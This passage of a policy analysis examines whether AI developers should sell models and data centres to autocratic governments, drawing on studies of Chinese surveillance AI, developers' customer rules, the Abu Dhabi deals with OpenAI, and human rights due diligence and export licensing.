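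Applied to foreign sales, this argument implies that a rule refusing only closed autocracies would miss some of the buyers with whom a sale could do most harm. A Gulf monarch already holds power and does not need a coup, so loyal AI would mainly reduce his risk of being overthrown, including by relatives and generals. A country with real but fragile elections has more to lose, because an elected president could use the same tools to stay in office for good. Forethought warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

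The prediction is also about AI systems that are more capable and more trusted than the ones governments use today. Replacing an army with AI takes robots, weapons and years of integration, and a government buying accounts for a permit office is far from able to do that. But a data centre will outlast the models that first run in it, so a seller has to consider what the buyer could do with later models.

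### What facial recognition did for Chinese police

The best evidence that AI helps an autocracy control its people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 in which police and other public security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. It then compared these purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news sources reported in prefectures, the level of government below the province.

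When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It was harder to find out whether the systems worked. Police buy most where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. To avoid this problem, the researchers used weather such as rain and thunder, which partly affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They first estimated how much unrest particular weather conditions would produce, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

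An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter, so weather that would normally bring eight extra incidents to a prefecture would bring about six. The reduction was about half where police had also bought surveillance cameras, though cameras alone had no such effect.

AI bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals, schools and public banks, had no statistically detectable effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that well-run or technologically advanced local governments had fewer protests regardless of police AI. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small, early example of the change that Amodei and Forethought fear.

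The police controlled their purchases, though not the weather, so some other difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues tested two likely explanations, past unrest and local leaders' hopes of promotion, and neither accounted for it. The main estimate is also rather imprecise. It is reasonable to believe the systems helped the police suppress unrest, but the exact figure of a quarter is less certain.

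### Which governments import surveillance AI

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2025 paper by the same researchers (Beraja, Kao and colleagues), identified 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly involving facial recognition. They started from a list of sources compiled by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and searched company announcements and news reports for more. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215.

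They divided the importing countries using Polity, an index that scores governments from −10 to 10, and counted those below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies. The table shows the average number of deals per country among the 100 largest economies.

| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

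Democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, partly because they are richer. The researchers therefore controlled for each buyer's economic size and distance from the seller, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies. On that basis, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales did not favor autocracies or weak democracies.

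Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese systems in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point increase in the chance of a deal that year. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did imports from the United States.

Countries that bought the technology during unrest tended to have worse elections afterwards, but Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that it caused this. A government that wants more control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. The link also appeared, less clearly, when autocracies and weak democracies bought American systems during unrest, so having an American supplier does not guarantee a better outcome.

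Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported the most Chinese AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported the least. This is weak evidence of a real difference. With so few countries, a gap at least that large would occur by chance almost one time in five, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The researchers also warn that their sample is small.

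*Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, an earlier version published by the Brookings Institution, recommends regulating AI trade the way governments regulate products with global externalities, meaning harms to people outside the sale. This fits the problem well, since neither the seller nor the purchasing ministry is harmed when police identify a protester.

### From facial recognition to general-purpose models

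Both studies concern facial recognition systems, and most of their data is from before large language models were widely available. Their measured effects, such as the one-quarter reduction in unrest, should therefore not be applied directly to a deal for Claude or GPT.

The way facial recognition helped governments may apply to general-purpose models better than the numbers do. Facial recognition reduced the work of identifying people at a protest. A general-purpose model can do the same for reading messages, summarising informers' reports and deciding whom to investigate, which used to take large numbers of staff. The model would still need data, just as facial recognition worked better with more cameras, so a government that already intercepts most communications would gain far more from it than one that doesn't.

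The reassuring result about hospitals and schools probably applies less well to general-purpose models. A facial-recognition system for a hospital entrance is of little use to the secret police unless someone connects it to their databases, but a general-purpose model bought for the same hospital can analyse a list of dissidents without modification.

Other differences may make frontier AI less useful to a repressive government than a surveillance system. A Chinese supplier usually hands over a surveillance system for the police to operate, while a developer that runs its own model can train it to refuse some requests, monitor for abuse and close the account. Citizens can also use general-purpose models, for instance to understand their legal rights or translate foreign news. No study comparable to *AI-tocracy* has yet measured the net effect of these differences.

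### Refusing a government or refusing its police

A seller that worries about repression can refuse the whole government, or only its police, army and intelligence services. Beraja and colleagues found that three of the 23 US companies in their export data had publicly restricted sales of surveillance AI. IBM's policy excluded buyers by regime type, Microsoft's excluded police departments, and Google's excluded all governments. These policies do not explain why China sold more to autocracies, because the pattern was much the same before the first policy in 2018.

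The evidence from China favours the narrower refusal, since only purchases by security bodies reduced unrest. The narrower refusal also lets a health ministry buy a tool that saves lives. But one part of a state can pass what it buys to another, and an autocracy has few courts or journalists to expose the transfer. How serious this risk is depends on the product.

| Purchase | Can the seller keep it from the security services? |
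|---|---|
| Accounts for a civilian agency on the developer's servers | Mostly, if the developer monitors use and can close the accounts |
| A model in the country, on servers the developer's staff run | Partly, if the developer can see which agencies use it |
| Model weights that the government holds | No |
| A data centre that a state-controlled company runs | No, because the operator can run an open model for anyone |

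A seller of accounts can refuse the police and be reasonably confident that it is serving only the rest of the government. If the state controls a data centre, the seller has to rely on the government's promise not to let the police use it, and so must decide whether to trust the government as a whole. Current US rules for the UAE barely reflect this difference, since they treat the armed forces more favourably than most state-owned companies.

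Military and intelligence customers should be considered separately from police. A friendly autocracy may face real attacks from abroad, and missile defence does little to help a ruler control the population. But the same intelligence service often watches both foreign enemies and domestic critics, and the seller can rarely tell which it is doing. Amodei supports supplying the defence and intelligence services of the United States and its democratic allies, but considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda illegitimate even in those countries. That position implies a stricter rule for autocracies, where fewer institutions can stop the government from turning a defence tool on the public.

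The best reason to consider regime type separately from a government's human rights record is that the record only shows what rulers have done with the tools they had. Chips and weights stay in the country for years, during which the tools will improve and the rulers may change. Elections, independent courts and a free press give people some chance of stopping a later abuse. Without them, the seller has little protection beyond the contract. These checks matter a great deal for a state-run data centre, but much less for an account that the developer can close the same day.

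## How developers treat regime type in their rules and in their deals

US export law lets sellers decide how much a buyer's regime type matters, and most developers have published little about how they weigh it. OpenAI has published the most. Since July 2026 it has had written principles that make a country's political system a factor when that country's security services or police want to buy. The principles do not cover civilian sales, and OpenAI has civilian partnerships in at least three autocracies, the largest of them in the UAE.

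### OpenAI's principles for security and police customers

OpenAI published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* on 8 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), staff from research, safety, policy and government partnerships helped draft them, and David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run the process. The principles apply to both existing and new contracts, including OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War.

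One of the four principles concerns the choice of customers. OpenAI gives priority to "partners who share our values", by which it means governments committed to using AI lawfully, accountably and for the benefit of their people. It expects to work with the United States and its allies, because it fears that authoritarian states will otherwise gain power at the expense of democracies. But alliance or partner status "is not enough on its own". OpenAI concedes that some important American partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It names no country, though the description fits the Gulf monarchies. In such cases strategic alignment may count, but it should not settle the question by itself. OpenAI will also consider:

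- democratic governance
- protection of individual rights and respect for human rights
- meaningful oversight
- the strength of the country's legal and accountability frameworks
- the specific risks of the proposed deployment

Even after a government passes, OpenAI still has to approve the particular use. It rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions and uses of force without proper human judgement, and any use that evades the law or official oversight. These limits apply to every customer. If a partner keeps acting against the principles, OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the partnership.

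Some limits on use work best in a country with independent courts. OpenAI's definition of mass domestic surveillance covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, and retaliation against people for "the lawful exercise of rights". In an absolute monarchy, the ruler can authorise the monitoring by decree and make criticism a crime. Police who then tracked a critic could argue that they had broken neither limit. OpenAI could answer that it also forbids help with gross violations of human rights, whatever local law permits. That rule would cover a campaign of persecution, but less clearly the arrest of one blogger. The limits on use therefore protect people least where the government is least accountable, so the decision whether to accept the customer at all matters more there.

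In a stricter clause, OpenAI writes that it should not deploy powerful systems "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". Taken literally, this would exclude the intelligence service of any state that has no independent court, parliamentary committee or inspector to supervise it. How much the clause excludes depends on who counts as an appropriate actor, since an autocracy can appoint an inspector who reports to the ruler.

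In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits to democratic oversight bodies. The programme might help a parliamentary committee in Canada keep up with the country's intelligence agencies, but it offers nothing in a country that has no such committee.

### What OpenAI leaves to its own judgement

The principles contain no scores, minimum standard or weights, so two careful reviewers could both follow them and reach opposite decisions about the same buyer. Suppose the UAE's interior ministry wanted a model to sort intelligence about a foreign armed group. The rulers of the seven emirates choose the country's president, and the Federal National Council is largely advisory, so the ministry would do badly on democratic governance and oversight. It would do well on strategic alignment, and the task has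 a legitimate purpose. One reviewer might approve the sale on condition that OpenAI could inspect the logs, and another might refuse because nobody independent could check what else the ministry did with the model.

Scores would narrow that discretion, but they have problems of their own. The two best-known indices come from Freedom House, an American non-profit that rates countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free, and V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that sorts governments into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. The two disagree about some countries, such as Jordan, which Freedom House raised to Partly Free in 2025 while V-Dem still classed it as a closed autocracy. V-Dem also classes India as an electoral autocracy, and OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) puts India among the countries with the most ChatGPT users.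 A developer that refused every government V-Dem considers autocratic would have to turn away India's. It could instead use a low rating to trigger a closer review.

OpenAI also does not name who decides. It promises "a set process" but does not describe it, give a deadline, or offer refused governments a way to appeal. The BIS rule on the UAE, by contrast, identifies the officials who judge an application and gives them 30 days.

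OpenAI compares its approach to common law, in which decisions accumulate as precedents and make the rules clearer. Courts publish their judgments, so people can criticise them and predict later ones. OpenAI commits to sharing its precedents only "with the company". Its employees will be able to predict its decisions, but foreign governments and the people they govern will not be able to predict or criticise them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a security contract may reveal what an agency is investigating. OpenAI could still publish how many governments of each regime type it has approved and refused.

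Outsiders therefore have to judge from OpenAI's announced partnerships. By July 2026 it had agreed to give access to its models for cyberdefence to cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and South Korea. It had a similar arrangement with EU institutions and a broader partnership with Britain. All nine countries are both democracies and treaty allies of the United States, so outsiders cannot tell from the list which of the two mattered to OpenAI. Its response to a request from an autocratic ally, or from a democracy outside America's alliances, would be a better test.

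A rule about individual governments is slightly awkward to apply to NATO, because one member, Turkey, is an electoral autocracy in V-Dem's classification. NATO's core institutions have used as many as 300 billion tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) in a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The access goes to NATO's own communications agency, so Turkey is not itself a customer, but it benefits from the better-defended networks. Few people would object to that, because finding flaws in the alliance's software gives the Turkish government no new power over its citizens.

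### What "democratic AI" means

OpenAI's civilian partnerships mostly fall under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) launched the programme to "spread democratic AI", offering governments help with data centres, a customised ChatGPT for their citizens and a fund for start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. It gave three examples: people are free to choose how they work with AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. All three concern how people and governments use the technology, and none requires the buyer to hold elections. A monarchy could give people that choice and allow free competition. The condition on government control is harder to meet, because little stops a ruler with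 few legal limits from using AI to gain control, and OpenAI did not explain who would check for this.

Two weeks after the launch, the UAE became the first partner. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the programme as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". OpenAI also used "rooted in democratic values" to describe its non-binding memorandum with the British government. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, presented the Emirati project as a chance to develop AI within "democratic rails", according to Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*. Because OpenAI has used this language for deals with both a parliamentary democracy and an absolute monarchy, a reviewer can't infer the buyer's form of government from it.

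The label makes more sense as a contrast with China. In Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, Lehane said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. On that view, an Emirati student who uses an American model gets freer answers than a Chinese model would give, regardless of who governs Abu Dhabi. This is plausible for a consumer account if the American model stays as open in the UAE as it is elsewhere. It is much less persuasive when the user is a ministry, because the ministry decides what the model works on.

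In July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman was still describing the AI race as one between democracies and authoritarian states (Stan 2026, *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*). That description leaves no obvious place for an authoritarian partner.

Axios reported that OpenAI would work closely with the US government to determine where its technology could go. In a May 2025 security paper, OpenAI promised to consult export-control officials, approve everyone with access to its models, and assess each new model before deployment, because some models may be too risky for certain environments. These steps protect the models from theft and misuse. Neither the launch announcement nor the security paper contains a test of the buyer's form of government.

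### Rules at the other developers

In 2024, Anthropic made an early exception for governments, letting "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action. Its bans on disinformation, weapons design, censorship and malicious hacking still applied, and the exception covered only models that Anthropic rated as fairly low risk.

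The announcement dealt mainly with US agencies and gave no criteria for selecting them. Anthropic wrote of helping "elected governments" serve their people, which suggests it had democracies in mind, but it did not make elections a condition. Its later restrictions on customers depend on location and ownership, and all six Gulf monarchies are eligible for ordinary accounts. Anthropic also has an Abu Dhabi investor, and *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts this connection with the company's warnings about repressive regimes.

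Meta has come closest to publishing a list of acceptable governments. Its usage policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, forbids military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, and it soon extended this to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and EU institutions. Freedom House rated all nine foreign countries Free that year, and all nine are also close American partners, as are OpenAI's cyber partners.

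An official in Berlin or Riyadh can tell from Meta's list where the country stands, but not from OpenAI's principles. However, Meta cannot stop a government that already has the weights from using them. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model.

Google has stated a preference for democracies but has no clear rule on regime type. In February 2025 it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The executives who announced the change wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share values such as freedom and human rights should work together. A few months earlier, Google Cloud had agreed to build an AI hub in Saudi Arabia with the country's sovereign wealth fund.

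Microsoft's best-known restriction applies to police departments that want facial recognition, rather than to a type of regime. xAI's published usage policy covers what users do, such as breaking the law or harming people. A foreign ministry cannot learn from either policy whether its country's political system will count against it.

### Who the announced partners are

OpenAI's January 2026 list has 11 countries in the main programme and four more that take part only in its education scheme. OpenAI added Chile in November 2026, in a partnership to train civil servants and help local start-ups. The table lists these 16 countries alongside well-known examples from other developers. The ratings come from the 2025 editions of both indices, which were available to reviewers when most of the deals were made. The last column gives each country's current group under the EAR.

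| Developer | Country | Freedom House | V-Dem | EAR group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, Slovakia, South Korea, United Kingdom | Free | Democracy | A:5 |
| OpenAI | Chile, Trinidad and Tobago | Free | Democracy | B |
| OpenAI | Jordan | Partly Free | Closed autocracy | D:3, D:4 |
| OpenAI | Kazakhstan | Not Free | Electoral autocracy | D:1, D:3 |
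| OpenAI, Microsoft | UAE | Not Free | Closed autocracy | A:5 |
| Anthropic | Iceland, United Kingdom | Free | Democracy | A:5 |
| Anthropic | Rwanda | Not Free | Electoral autocracy | B |
| xAI | El Salvador | Partly Free | Electoral autocracy | B |
| Google, xAI | Saudi Arabia | Not Free | Closed autocracy | D:3, D:4 |

Freedom House rated two of OpenAI's 16 partner countries Not Free, and V-Dem classed three as autocracies. V-Dem counted slightly more autocracies than democracies worldwide in the same edition, so OpenAI's partners are much more democratic than a random selection of countries would be. This could reflect a policy of favoring democracies, but rich countries are both better customers and more often democratic, so the numbers would look similar if OpenAI had chosen partners only for commercial reasons.

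The count also gives equal weight to very different deals. Jordan and Kazakhstan joined a programme that brings AI tools into schools and universities. The UAE has that programme too, along with what OpenAI calls the largest AI infrastructure project in the Middle East. Some of the partnerships in democracies are barely sales to a government. In Australia, for example, OpenAI's main partner is NEXTDC, a data-centre company.

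Other developers' deals with autocracies follow a similar pattern. Anthropic works with Rwanda's government on education and health, and xAI's agreement with El Salvador puts its Grok chatbot in public schools. Saudi Arabia, like the UAE, is getting data centres. Developers that publish lists of governments for military or cyber work include only democracies. Developers seem to apply a stricter standard to security agencies than to schools, which fits the evidence from China that police purchases did the harm. But a large data centre belongs to neither category, and the Gulf states have obtained theirs under the looser civilian standard.

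The country groups are no substitute for a regime rating, since the UAE is in A:5 and Chile, a stable democracy, is not.

### The Abu Dhabi agreements

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements with organisations in Abu Dhabi while the emirate's crown prince watched. Gulf News carried the state news agency's account of the agreements in *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026).

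| OpenAI's partner | What the agreement covers |
|---|---|
| The Abu Dhabi government | Checking applications against government rules, beginning with food imports |
| ADNOC, the state oil company, and Inception42 | Operational, investment and commercial decisions |
| Mubadala and Inception42 | Analysing investments, finding opportunities and assessing risk |
| Inception42 | Five years of work to spread AI in government, companies and education |

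OpenAI's national security principles do not apply to the food import pilot, because a food safety authority is neither a security service nor a police force. The pilot would probably meet them anyway, since officials can trace each of the system's assessments to a particular rule and make the final decision themselves.

But the same method works for any written rule. The government has turned "a defined set" of policies into a form that AI can read, and it can presumably add more. A system that checks import permits could also check applications to open a newspaper or hold a public meeting. People in Abu Dhabi have few ways to get a bad rule removed before officials automate it. OpenAI could reduce this risk by approving each new set of rules separately, though neither side has announced such a condition.

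The five-year agreement is harder to assess because its published description refers only to "government" and names no agencies, so it is unclear whether the police, the courts or the intelligence services are covered. If one of them became a customer, OpenAI would have to apply its principles and decide whether the agency was eligible, but it could do so only if it knew about the customer. Inception42 will work with OpenAI to deliver the services, and its parent company, G42, is chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. OpenAI may therefore depend on a company he chairs to tell it when a security agency wants access.

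Altman justified the deals by their benefits, not by appeal to democracy. In a statement that the state news agency quoted, he praised Abu Dhabi and the UAE for making sure that AI's benefits "reach everyone", and spoke of "a shared commitment to safety, accessibility and responsible innovation". This is a fair argument for food permits, but it does not explain how OpenAI judged the government as a partner, or what the company would refuse to do for it. OpenAI was also seeking Middle Eastern investors at the time, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026).

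OpenAI has a better defence in rules it published nine months earlier. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out "red-line principles" for every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. They forbid using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode people's participation in civic life, so even civilian agencies face limits. But OpenAI can enforce these principles only if it can see when a customer breaks them, and neither OpenAI nor Abu Dhabi has disclosed how much of the permit pilot OpenAI can monitor.

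#### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

On the day OpenAI published those rules, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The details were not final, and OpenAI planned to keep offering the ordinary version there.

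OpenAI's rules might not prevent this. For products that it provides directly to consumers, OpenAI allows localisation to change a chatbot's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented", and it promises to tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons. A version that G42 helps to build for officials could fall outside these commitments, and only OpenAI's more general rules would then apply.

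How much this matters depends on who uses the chatbot. Civil servants already know the government's line, so a version that helps them draft letters would change little. But if ministries used the same version to answer residents' questions, residents could get the monarchy's view of events from a system they trusted as ChatGPT. Albergotti argues that governments will find AI harder to control than social media, because users can trick a model into ignoring its restrictions or run an open model on their own devices. That is probably right about determined users, but most people will use whatever chatbot is on the government's website.

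### Safety frameworks and state laws

A developer's safety framework explains how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. These frameworks are built around what a model can do rather than who the customer is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, tracks whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. Anthropic and Google organise their frameworks in much the same way.

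The customer's identity can matter once a model is dangerous enough. OpenAI's framework lists limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now vet organisations that want their strongest hacking models. This vetting is meant to find out whether the customer would misuse the models' hacking abilities. But a secret police force could use an ordinary model to summarise informers' reports, so a framework that looks for dangerous capabilities would not flag the sale.

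California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same gap. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapons attack. Years of arrests, each affecting one person, would not meet that definition. Before releasing a new model, a developer must also publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but it need not disclose which governments are customers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law and also does not require developers to check a buyer's form of government.

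SB 53 could still give a customer rule some force if a developer adopted one. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its published framework. OpenAI keeps its national security principles in a separate document. If it moved the eligibility test into its safety framework, the state could arguably hold it to that test, although a court might limit the law to the parts of a framework that deal with catastrophic risk. For now, OpenAI can change the principles at any time, though it has promised to communicate any changes directly.

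## Checking a government buyer's human rights record

Regime type describes a whole country, but a sale goes to one agency. A vaccination service and a secret police force under the same ruler pose very different risks. Human rights due diligence, which focuses on the agency, is a supplier's process for finding, reducing and reporting the harm its sale may do to people's rights. OpenAI's principles for security customers list respect for human rights as a factor but don't explain how to check it. The United Nations and the US State Department each offer a method, though neither can force a company to use it.

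### The two standards

The UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under the principles, a company should adopt a human rights policy, carry out due diligence, and help put right any harm it causes or contributes to.

A supplier's responsibility depends on its connection to the harm. If a developer trained a model to identify government critics for the police, it would contribute to the arrests that followed. If officers used an ordinary chatbot for the same purpose, against the developer's terms, the harm would be linked to the developer's product, but the developer would not have contributed to it. The developer should still try to prevent or reduce the harm, but it has no responsibility under the principles to compensate the victims.

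On 30 September 2020 the State Department published guidance that applies these principles to sales to foreign governments. It covers any product a buyer can use to monitor people or exploit sensitive data about them, whether or not the supplier permits that use, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020). A chatbot that can summarise uploaded messages fits that description. The guidance also covers private buyers with close ties to a government, so a supplier would still have to do the check if the buyer were G42 instead of a ministry.

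The US State Department calls its 2020 guidance voluntary. The guidance came out two years before ChatGPT, and its examples include sensors, biometric identification and location trackers. The department's *Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights* (2025) confirms that the UN principles apply to AI but says AI-specific advice on due diligence is under-developed. A reviewer therefore has to adapt the 2020 guidance to a product that can do almost any office task.

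### How a supplier would carry out the check

The reviewer begins with the product, asking mainly whether the buyer could use it, without modification, to collect data about identifiable people or draw sensitive conclusions from such data. A facial-recognition camera might fail this test while a hospital's scheduling software passes, but general-purpose models and data centres nearly always fail, so the test seldom separates safe sales of frontier AI from dangerous ones. Asking how much the sale adds to what the buyer can already do is still useful. A police force that can already download an open model gains less from a basic chatbot than from a system that can work through millions of messages a day.

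The reviewer then has to find out exactly which agency will log in and whether it has targeted journalists or members of minorities, provides security services or works closely with an agency that does, or has misused similar products before. The State Department suggests reading its annual country reports, news coverage and the work of non-governmental organisations, and contacting US embassies.

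A clean record may only mean that nobody was able to report abuses. In *Business and human rights in the United States*, the Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct, warns that restrictions on civil society create an "information black box" for companies and investors. A government that jails its critics will have fewer local groups documenting what its police do. In such a country, a reviewer should give little weight to a lack of complaints and more to reports from exiles, former officials and researchers abroad.

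Next come the country's laws and courts. The State Department's warning signs include:

- vague or secret laws on intercepting communications
- official access to company data without reasonable safeguards
- no independent oversight of how agencies collect and share data
- heavy state ownership of telecommunications networks
- rules that require companies to keep data in the country

The last of these signs is awkward for AI suppliers, because keeping data in the country is the main attraction of the locally hosted services they sell to governments. Most of the other signs are common in the Gulf too. But a warning sign is only a reason to ask further questions. Germany, for example, might want its health records kept in Germany for reasons unrelated to repression.

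The reviewer also looks at the companies between the supplier and the agency. If a local contractor such as Inception42 delivers the service, the supplier needs to know who else the contractor serves and whether it can add users on its own.

The reviewer considers safeguards only after these steps. The State Department recommends that the supplier remove features the buyer does not need, write specific human rights limits into the contract, and keep the right to end access if it finds evidence of misuse. Where practicable, the department prefers cloud access to installation on the buyer's premises, and licence keys that need regular renewal to permanent ones. These measures work well for an API account but do very little once a government holds chips or model weights, so the earlier steps matter most for the largest sales.

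The guidance also recommends a secure way to report misuse, including anonymously. This works less well for AI than for a visible product such as a street camera, because someone arrested after a model has sorted their messages will probably never learn that a model was involved. The supplier may hear about misuse only from an official or one of its own engineers.

After the sale, the supplier should repeat the review before renewing the contract, before the customer takes up a new activity, and when the country's politics change. If it receives a credible and serious complaint, it should disable the product or limit support until it finishes investigating. It should also report publicly on its due diligence at least once a year.

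#### Refusing or withdrawing

The State Department asks suppliers to consider declining or ending a sale if they find that the buyer will likely misuse the product. It sets no percentage for "likely". Under the UN principles, a supplier that is linked to harm but has not contributed to it should consider how much influence it has over the customer, how crucial the relationship is to its business, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people.

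A developer might reasonably stay for a few months if a hospital depends on its model and the misuse is minor. The importance of the relationship is easier to use as an excuse for staying. A supplier with a large share of its computing power in one country can always argue that the host government is crucial to its business, and it is also the least likely to judge that government's abuses impartially.

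### Whether the US guidance still stands

The State Department does not appear to have withdrawn the 2020 guidance, but it has weakened the office and the reports that the guidance depends on.

The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025) describes a reorganisation that closed most offices in the US State Department's human rights bureau, including most of those whose staff followed particular countries. A supplier that asks the bureau about a foreign interior ministry may therefore find fewer staff who know that ministry.

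The department also shortened its country reports. The edition covering 2024, published in August 2025, has no dedicated discussion of privacy, fair trials, freedom of assembly, or the right to take part in elections. These are among the subjects a reviewer assessing an AI sale most needs covered. Some human rights organisations argued that the reports treated countries differently depending on their governments' relations with the Trump administration, though a department spokesperson defended the reports. If the critics are right, the reports will be least reliable on close partners such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

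Amnesty International USA's *Rights Groups Raise Alarm Over Reports of State Department’s Restriction* (February 2026) responded to reports that the State Department had also told its staff to stop using certain organisations and media outlets as sources, including groups that promote racial justice or transgender rights. A careful supplier can still follow the 2020 method, but it should read the older country reports alongside the new ones and rely more on UN bodies and independent researchers.

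### The same contract for two ministries

Suppose the health and interior ministries of an invented country each order 2,000 one-year chatbot accounts from a developer. Staff will be able to upload files, and the model will run on the developer's own servers. The country's parliament is elected, but police have arrested several journalists, judges rarely rule against the government, and a recent law lets the police demand data from any public body without a court order.

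| Step | Health ministry | Interior ministry |
|---|---|---|
| What the product could do there | Summarise clinic reports, draft letters, track medicine stocks | Summarise police files, informers' reports and intercepted messages |
| The agency's record | No known targeting of critics | Its police arrested the journalists |
| Laws and courts | Police could demand patients' data and staff's chat histories | No court is likely to stop misuse |
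| Other users | A local contractor manages the accounts | The intelligence service shares the ministry's network |
| Useful safeguards | No patients' names, short storage of chats, alerts for new groups of users | Few, because ordinary police work and repression look alike in the logs |
| Decision | Accept with conditions | Refuse the general accounts |

Selling to the health ministry still carries some risk. If hospitals must tell the police about patients with gunshot wounds, someone could ask the model to list everyone treated after a protest. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping patients' records out of the service at first and limiting it to letters, inventory and public health advice. It can also store chats for only a few days so that the police have less to demand, though the developer will then have less evidence for investigating complaints.

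The same features have a much more dangerous use in the interior ministry. An officer who asks for a summary of 300 witness statements might be solving a murder or preparing to arrest a newspaper's sources. The developer can see the request but usually cannot tell which purpose it serves, and no local court is likely to find out. A contract that forbids persecution would not solve this problem.

A refusal need not cover everything the interior ministry does. In many countries such a ministry also issues passports and runs the fire service. The developer could offer a public chatbot that answers questions about passport forms, provided it uses only published documents and officials cannot read what people ask. The developer would have to review the chatbot as a separate product from the 2,000 accounts.

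Changing how the model is delivered could reverse the first answer. If the health ministry wanted to hold the model weights itself, its good record would not help much, because another agency could be using the model a week later. A single human rights score for the country would ignore differences in agency and delivery, and would give the two ministries the same result.

### Human rights in export licence review

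BIS has its own human rights test, but it applies only to exports that need a licence. The test comes from *Crime control and detection*, a section of the EAR in the Code of Federal Regulations that covers police equipment such as batons, restraints, stun guns and fingerprint analysers. Under this section, BIS generally looks favourably on applications for these items unless there is civil disorder in the country or region, or a risk that someone will use them to violate human rights.

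AI chips are not crime control items, because the crime control section covers computers only if they are for fingerprint work. In October 2020, however, BIS's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* extended the human rights test to almost all other items that need a licence. BIS now considers human rights whenever a buyer could use such an item "specifically to violate or abuse human rights", unless the item is controlled only because it is in short supply.

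A supplier might argue that the word "specifically" limits the rule to purpose-built surveillance equipment and so excludes AI servers, which can analyse intercepted calls but can also forecast the weather. BIS seems to read the rule more broadly. In *Human Rights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023), it describes the test as applying to almost all licence applications for items on the Commerce Control List. Its reviewers consider the item, the country, the end user, the intended use, the risk of diversion, and any safeguards. Exporters must include relevant human rights facts in their applications and may not ignore what they learn in the normal course of business.

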